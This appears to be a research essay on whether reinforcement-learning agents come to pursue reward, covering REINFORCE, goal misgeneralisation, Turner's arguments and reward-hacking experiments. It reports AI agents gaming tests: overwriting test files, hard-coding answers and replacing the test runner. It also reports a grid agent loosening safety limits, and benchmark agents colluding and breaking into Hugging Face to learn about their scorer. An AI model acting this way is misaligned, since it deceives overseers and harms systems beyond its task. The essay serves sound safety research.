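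The mechanism is plausible even if the numbers are uncertain. In one example, an agent that maintains a power grid's software is scored on the number of outages and whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent couldn't do this much damage, and a third theorem accordingly shows that limiting how hard the agent optimises can make even a poor proxy useful. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some degree of optimisation do better than the best ignorant policy, provided that ignorant policies differ in how well they actually perform.

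Developers already impose limits of this kind when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during reinforcement learning or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, since their theorems assume an objective fixed in advance. They add that developers usually deploy trained systems with frozen parameters. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise anything, though it may behave as if it did, and the theorems don't establish when it would be safe.

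## Whether trained systems come to want reward

The power-seeking and shutdown results assume an agent that already maximises some objective. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to produce an agent, but that agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on. If it does, the theorems about reward maximisers apply to it, as does the argument that AIXI would take control of its own reward channel. Otherwise, researchers have to find out what the agent pursues before applying any of these results.

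### What a reward does to a network

A utility function describes what an agent pursues. A reward in training is a number that the training program uses to change the agent's parameters. A basic program of this kind, REINFORCE, updates the network's weights θ by

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a given s)

for each action a that the agent took in a state s. Here π(a given s) is the probability that the network gave to that action, G is the return that followed, and α is the learning rate. The last factor, ∇ log π, is the direction in which the weights have to move to make the action more likely.

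For example, a delivery robot's network might have a single weight, w. When its camera shows a red door, the robot goes through with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The gradient ∇ log π is 1 − p if the robot goes through the door and −p if it drives past. If α is 1 and w starts at 0, p starts at 0.5. The robot goes through, finds the customer, and the program records a return of 1. The update adds 1 × 1 × 0.5 to w, which raises p to 0.62. A second success adds 0.38 to w and raises p to 0.71.

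The network now consists of one number, w = 0.88, which links red doors to driving forward. It contains nothing about customers, parcels or reward. The training program used the return to update w, but the network never received the return as an input. If the programmer switches off learning and the customer moves to a house with a blue door, the robot will still go through the red door 71% of the time. Even with learning on, a wasted trip has G = 0 and leaves w unchanged, so the probability stays at 71% until the robot gets a reward by driving past.

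A larger network might well represent reward. The update neither requires this nor rules it out, because it strengthens whatever computation made the rewarded action more likely. That computation could be "go through red doors", "find the customer" or "do whatever will get a good score", and if all three lead to the same action, the return is the same for each.

### Training objectives and learned objectives

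In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered trained networks that are themselves optimisers, which they called mesa-optimisers ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). They asked when training produces a mesa-optimiser and how its objective differs from the one that the training algorithm optimises.

Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, gave an informal version of the argument in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019). His slogan was that "optimised" does not mean "optimising". Manufacturers have optimised the bottle cap, but a bottle cap pursues nothing. Evolution optimised people for replication. People pursue goals such as starting a family or leaving a legacy, but they seldom pursue replication itself, since if they did, far more of them would donate eggs and sperm.

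Mikulik imagined an agent that learns to reach the exits of mazes where every exit door is red. Its trainers then freeze the network and put it in mazes with blue exit doors and red objects. The agent might go to the exits, walk into walls, or competently navigate to the red objects in every maze. In the last case, its goal, if it has one, is different from the goal of an agent that goes to the exits, though the same reward function could have produced either agent.

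He also argued that a network can't be pursuing the reward, because it picks each action without access to the reward signal. This seems too strong, because an agent can pursue something it only infers, as Hibbard did when he cared about dogs he couldn't see. Similarly, a network that has read about how graders work could aim at a grade it never observes. It is still true that any objective inside the network is separate from the reward and may not match it. Mikulik used "utility" loosely for this internal objective and did not claim that trained agents maximise expected utility.

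In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported what they called the first empirical demonstrations of this kind of failure. In one, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but kept heading right and could miss the coin. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. Further tests suggested that the CoinRun agent had learned to move right rather than to move towards a wall, two behaviours that would have looked the same in training.

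The agent that ran past the coin had kept its skills but applied them to something other than the source of its reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from an ordinary loss of ability, which they illustrated by changing the contrast of the picture so that the agent could no longer read it.

These results refute the idea that training an agent on a reward guarantees that the agent will seek that reward everywhere. They are weaker evidence about systems with more knowledge, because nothing during training distinguished "reach the coin" from "go right", and these small networks had no other information about what their designers were scoring. Levine writes that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from how developers trained it would be an important advance, which implies that no such theory exists yet.

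### Turner's two claims

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorem, went further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He claimed that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal as their main goal. He also claimed that reward is not a kind of utility function, because it shapes the agent's computations and does not express how good an outcome is.

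The first claim depends on what counts as valuing reward. Turner called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. Someone who would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza meets this definition, whether or not they explicitly calculate pleasure.

He then described a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press causes an update that strengthens the computations active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner thought it would still have no reason to seize the button for the sake of reward, since no update has ever strengthened a thought about obtaining updates. The robot could also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish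 on the floor. Omohundro's book-loving agent avoided becoming an arsonist by the same reasoning. In a footnote, however, Turner passed on a remark by Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, that such a robot might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values.

Turner answered the obvious objection, that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Like Mikulik, he cited evolution as evidence that selecting for a quantity is not enough to produce a desire for it.

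Another reply is that methods like value iteration are proven to converge to the policy with the highest return. Turner pointed out that value iteration spreads the value of a distant reward back to every state from which the agent could reach it. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent following the resulting policy would travel there. People's brains don't force them to do this, because people who never try the drug never learn from its reward. A real agent also can't try every action, and one that tried to would soon destroy itself.

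This argument works well against the view that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. It is less convincing as a prediction, because the story assumes that the robot cares about rubbish before it knows what reward is. Turner noted at the time that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

### Equal utilities, different training

The red door example supports Turner's second claim. Adding the same constant to every utility never changes a decision, but adding one to every return can change what the robot learns. Suppose the programmer adds 10 to every return, so that going through the door earns 11 and driving past earns 10, and that the robot, starting with w = 0, drives past on its first attempt. Under the original rewards, G was 0 and w did not change. With the added 10, the update is 1 × 10 × (−0.5) = −5, and the probability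 of going through the door drops to 0.7%. The robot may need well over a hundred visits before it tries the door again, and each time it drives past, the update makes another attempt less likely.

The two reward functions are the same utility function by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, but they affect this robot very differently. Anyone who thinks of reward only as a statement of what is good would miss this difference.

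On average, though, the constant does not change the update. Going through the door has probability p and adds 10(1 − p) to the update, while driving past has probability 1 − p and subtracts 10p, so the two cancel when weighted by their probabilities. The average update still points towards a higher expected return, which is why programmers call the algorithm an optimiser. Turner is right about what an individual reward does, but the designer can still use the return to rank policies, and when used this way the return is a utility function over histories.

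### Planners around and inside the network

In September 2023 Turner added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free methods don't use a model of the environment to plan ahead.

The restriction matters because some systems do search for reward while they run. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, examines possible continuations before each move and favours moves with a high estimated value, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Similarly, a developer can generate many answers with a language model, score them with a learned reward model, and show the user the highest-scoring one. The system as a whole optimises the learned reward, even if the language model inside it does not.

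The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that Turner's claim fails even with the restriction, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans. In his example, one of two levers gives a reward, and a simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then freezes the network's weights and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the left one forever. A second network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained with levers that sometimes swap. When its weights are frozen and the levers are swapped, it pulls the left lever a few more times and then switches to the right.

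Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that the levers swapped just before the first failure. A failure is four times as likely if they have swapped, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. After three failures in a row the odds are 64 to 99, and after four they are 256 to 99, so the best policy is to change levers after the fourth. A network that has learned this policy acts as if it had a model of the levers and used it to get as much reward as possible. REINFORCE can strengthen a network that contains such a model, even though the algorithm itself does not contain one.

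Gwern added that the reverse also happens. Planning takes a lot of computation, so once a planner has solved a problem, training can replace it with a rule that takes less, such as "change levers after so many failures". The name of the training algorithm therefore doesn't show whether the trained system pursues reward.

The example shows that an algorithm that doesn't plan for reward can train a network that does. It doesn't show that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task. To find out whether the network prefers reward to the task, an experimenter would need a case where getting the reward and doing the task require different actions.

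### Reward hacking and four possible motives

Reward hacking by language models seems to provide many such cases. For example, a model asked to write a program may instead copy the expected outputs from the test file. People have asked Turner whether this proves him wrong.

He replied that "reward hacking" has covered two behaviours since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. The other is finding an unintended way to produce outputs that score well, which researchers also call specification gaming. Turner's essay concerned the first, and he judged that almost everything people had observed in language models was the second. He cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually led models from minor dishonesty towards editing their own reward function. The models edited it in far fewer than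 1% of about 33,000 trials. He would have predicted this result, though a model might also leave its reward function alone because it has learned that people forbid tampering.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it wants reward. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating how people write about AI. It may also want the reward as a means to something else.

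Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early enough for training to strengthen them. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that both chooses the reward signal over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tries to influence the signal itself.

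At least four things could explain why a system hacks a test. It might want the reward that updates its weights, or a high score from whoever is evaluating it. It might want to complete the task but poorly understand what that means. Or it might have no goal at all, only habits that worked in training. These explanations lead to different behaviour in situations that training didn't cover.

| What drives the system | It can fake a pass in a test that won't affect its training | It can finish the task, but nobody will score it | An unfamiliar test has a new loophole |
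|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | no reason to fake | no reason to finish | searches for it if the run counts for training |
| A high score | fakes | no reason to finish | searches for it |
| Completing the task | doesn't fake | finishes | ignores it |
| Habits | fakes if the test resembles training | finishes if the task resembles training | usually misses it |

The table is a simplification, because a system has to know, or think it knows, whether a run counts for training, and a real system may have a mixture of these motives. A system with quite different goals could also seek reward in training so that the updates don't change those goals. But the table still shows which experiments would be informative.

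### Training models to cheat

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, ran an experiment that bears on the last column. They used reinforcement learning to train two openly available language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with loopholes. Nobody told the models about the loopholes, but both learned to exploit them. They overwrote test files, hard-coded expected answers, and defined objects that count as equal to anything. One set of tasks was meant to prevent any single trick from working throughout, but GPT-OSS got around this by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" first, which Kimi never did.

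The trained models also cheated more than the originals in environments they had not seen, including a chess game against a strong program. In one new environment, where the task was to speed up a calculation by acquiring more processors than allowed, the model became steadily more likely to cheat during training. It cheated mainly by computing the answers in advance, which the experimenters had not planned for.

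This transfer had limits. The models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. In a maze environment, they could have found the file containing the reward function, but they usually didn't look for it. The few times a model did find it, it exploited it successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward. Such a drive should have improved scores fairly evenly wherever they could be manipulated, which didn't happen. The models come closest to the table's row for habits, with some signs of score-seeking in tasks like those they trained on.

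Their result qualifies the claim in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that reward hacking is "highly generalizable". Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that the result has limits. Nearly all the training tasks involved software, and longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more consistent reward-seeker. A slight penalty for long answers may also have discouraged the models from exploring.

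In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that cheating in training can make a model worse in other ways. They gave a model synthetic documents describing the hacks available in coding environments that the company used for real training, then trained it in those environments. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the model then showed strong misalignment on all the tests, including sabotage, cooperation with malicious actors, and pretending to accept its training. Three measures prevented this: stopping the hacking, adding more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable there.

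A reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026 found consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment. Its overall misalignment scores were about 4 to 12% in the best cases and varied widely between runs. Yudelson and Ivanov used the Anthropic team's six tests. Both before and after training, their two models scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted its monitoring. They also told the models during training that hacking was evil and absolutely forbidden, expecting that learning to disobey might corrupt them more generally. Hacking dipped briefly and then recovered, and the misalignment scores barely changed. Both models do become misaligned after supervised training, when they learn to imitate suitable examples.

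Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it would fit the Anthropic result, because a system that only wanted reward would not commit sabotage in a test with no obvious score. Such broad misalignment is a reason for concern about training on faulty rewards, but weak evidence that the system has come to want reward.

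### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides evidence about agents' motives from outside a designed experiment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents wrote as they joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

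Each agent had to attack a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string called a flag. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they worked out how to compute the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without exploiting the specified vulnerability. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about that scorer.

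The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their apparent motives. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
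| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main motive seemed to be understanding the evaluator or getting its source code. For roughly 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' records.

This looks much more like pursuit of a score than like habit or an ordinary desire to do the task. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified vulnerability, so an agent that cared about the task would have reported that it was impossible. Instead, many looked for ways to make a false solution look genuine. OpenAI used no scorer that read transcripts, and the computed flags would have earned full marks. The agents were therefore trying to satisfy an evaluator that they had only inferred from a paper, which is hard to explain as a reflex. Mikulik's point about access is also limited, because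 an agent can aim at a score it never sees.

This does not imply that the agents wanted reward. The attack took place in an evaluation, and evaluations normally measure a model without updating it. The transcripts don't show whether the agents valued the score for itself, treated it as the definition of their task, or confused the evaluation with training. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

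Some agents also gave up their own chances to help the rest. One with a large budget left reasoned that it had almost no chance of succeeding, and ended its run early so that its submission would reveal how the scorer worked. Another planned a similar experiment but called it off because it might lose its own pass. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to end its run early, as the first one did. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it.

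The numbers are also uncertain because AI agents produced the labels. The investigators found these agents often unreliable and did not have time to check the labels in detail. The sample includes only agents that had already joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the message board, so the 97% does not measure how many agents in general would target a scorer.

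### Reward as evidence of value

Philosophers who use reinforcement learning to explain human and animal minds face a version of the same question. In a May 2026 talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx said that reward is supposed to be both a simple signal that updates what an animal expects and the thing the animal is ultimately trying to get.

The first role is clearest in temporal-difference learning, which extends Rescorla and Wagner's formula by also counting the value of the next situation. If a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, the value of the sound goes up, and the sound comes to predict something good.

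One view identifies reward with the innate signals that food, sex and injury produce. These are simple enough to drive learning, but if they are also the goal, then science and love are only means to more signals, and the best life is spent pressing a button that produces them. Another view identifies reward with achieving one's deepest goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. This view doesn't imply that pressing the button is the best life, but people acquire such goals by learning, which already requires an objective.

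De Font-Reaulx's solution separates the two roles. A reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and the agent pursues that quantity rather than the signal. He compares this with sight, where the brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the signals are not themselves the distance. In his formal model, an unknown parameter θ determines the basic value of each step, and the agent updates its probabilities for θ after each observation. Reflection can also change the estimate directly. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less without taking a bite.

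An agent like this has no reason to manufacture its own reward signals. A signal it triggers with an electrode is not evidence of basic value, just as a beep was not evidence of a delivery when the robot held a copied label up to its scanner.

The conclusion depends on the agent knowing where the signal came from. De Font-Reaulx notes that plain temporal-difference learning also reaches the right values if the signal is unbiased and the learner keeps a separate estimate for each situation, but not if the signal is systematically misleading. The taste of sugar is misleading in this way if basic value depends on healthy eating. A learner that only applies the update rule would treat the electrode as a source of value and keep returning to it.

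The theory is also mainly about natural agents, and it describes a way reward can work without showing that training an AI system will make reward work that way. REINFORCE gives the network no information about whether a return was evidence of something else. A network could come to represent a hidden quantity such as "what the designers want", with scores as evidence for it, or it could equally come to represent the score as the thing that matters. The training data may fit both, as in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example of the box and the camera.
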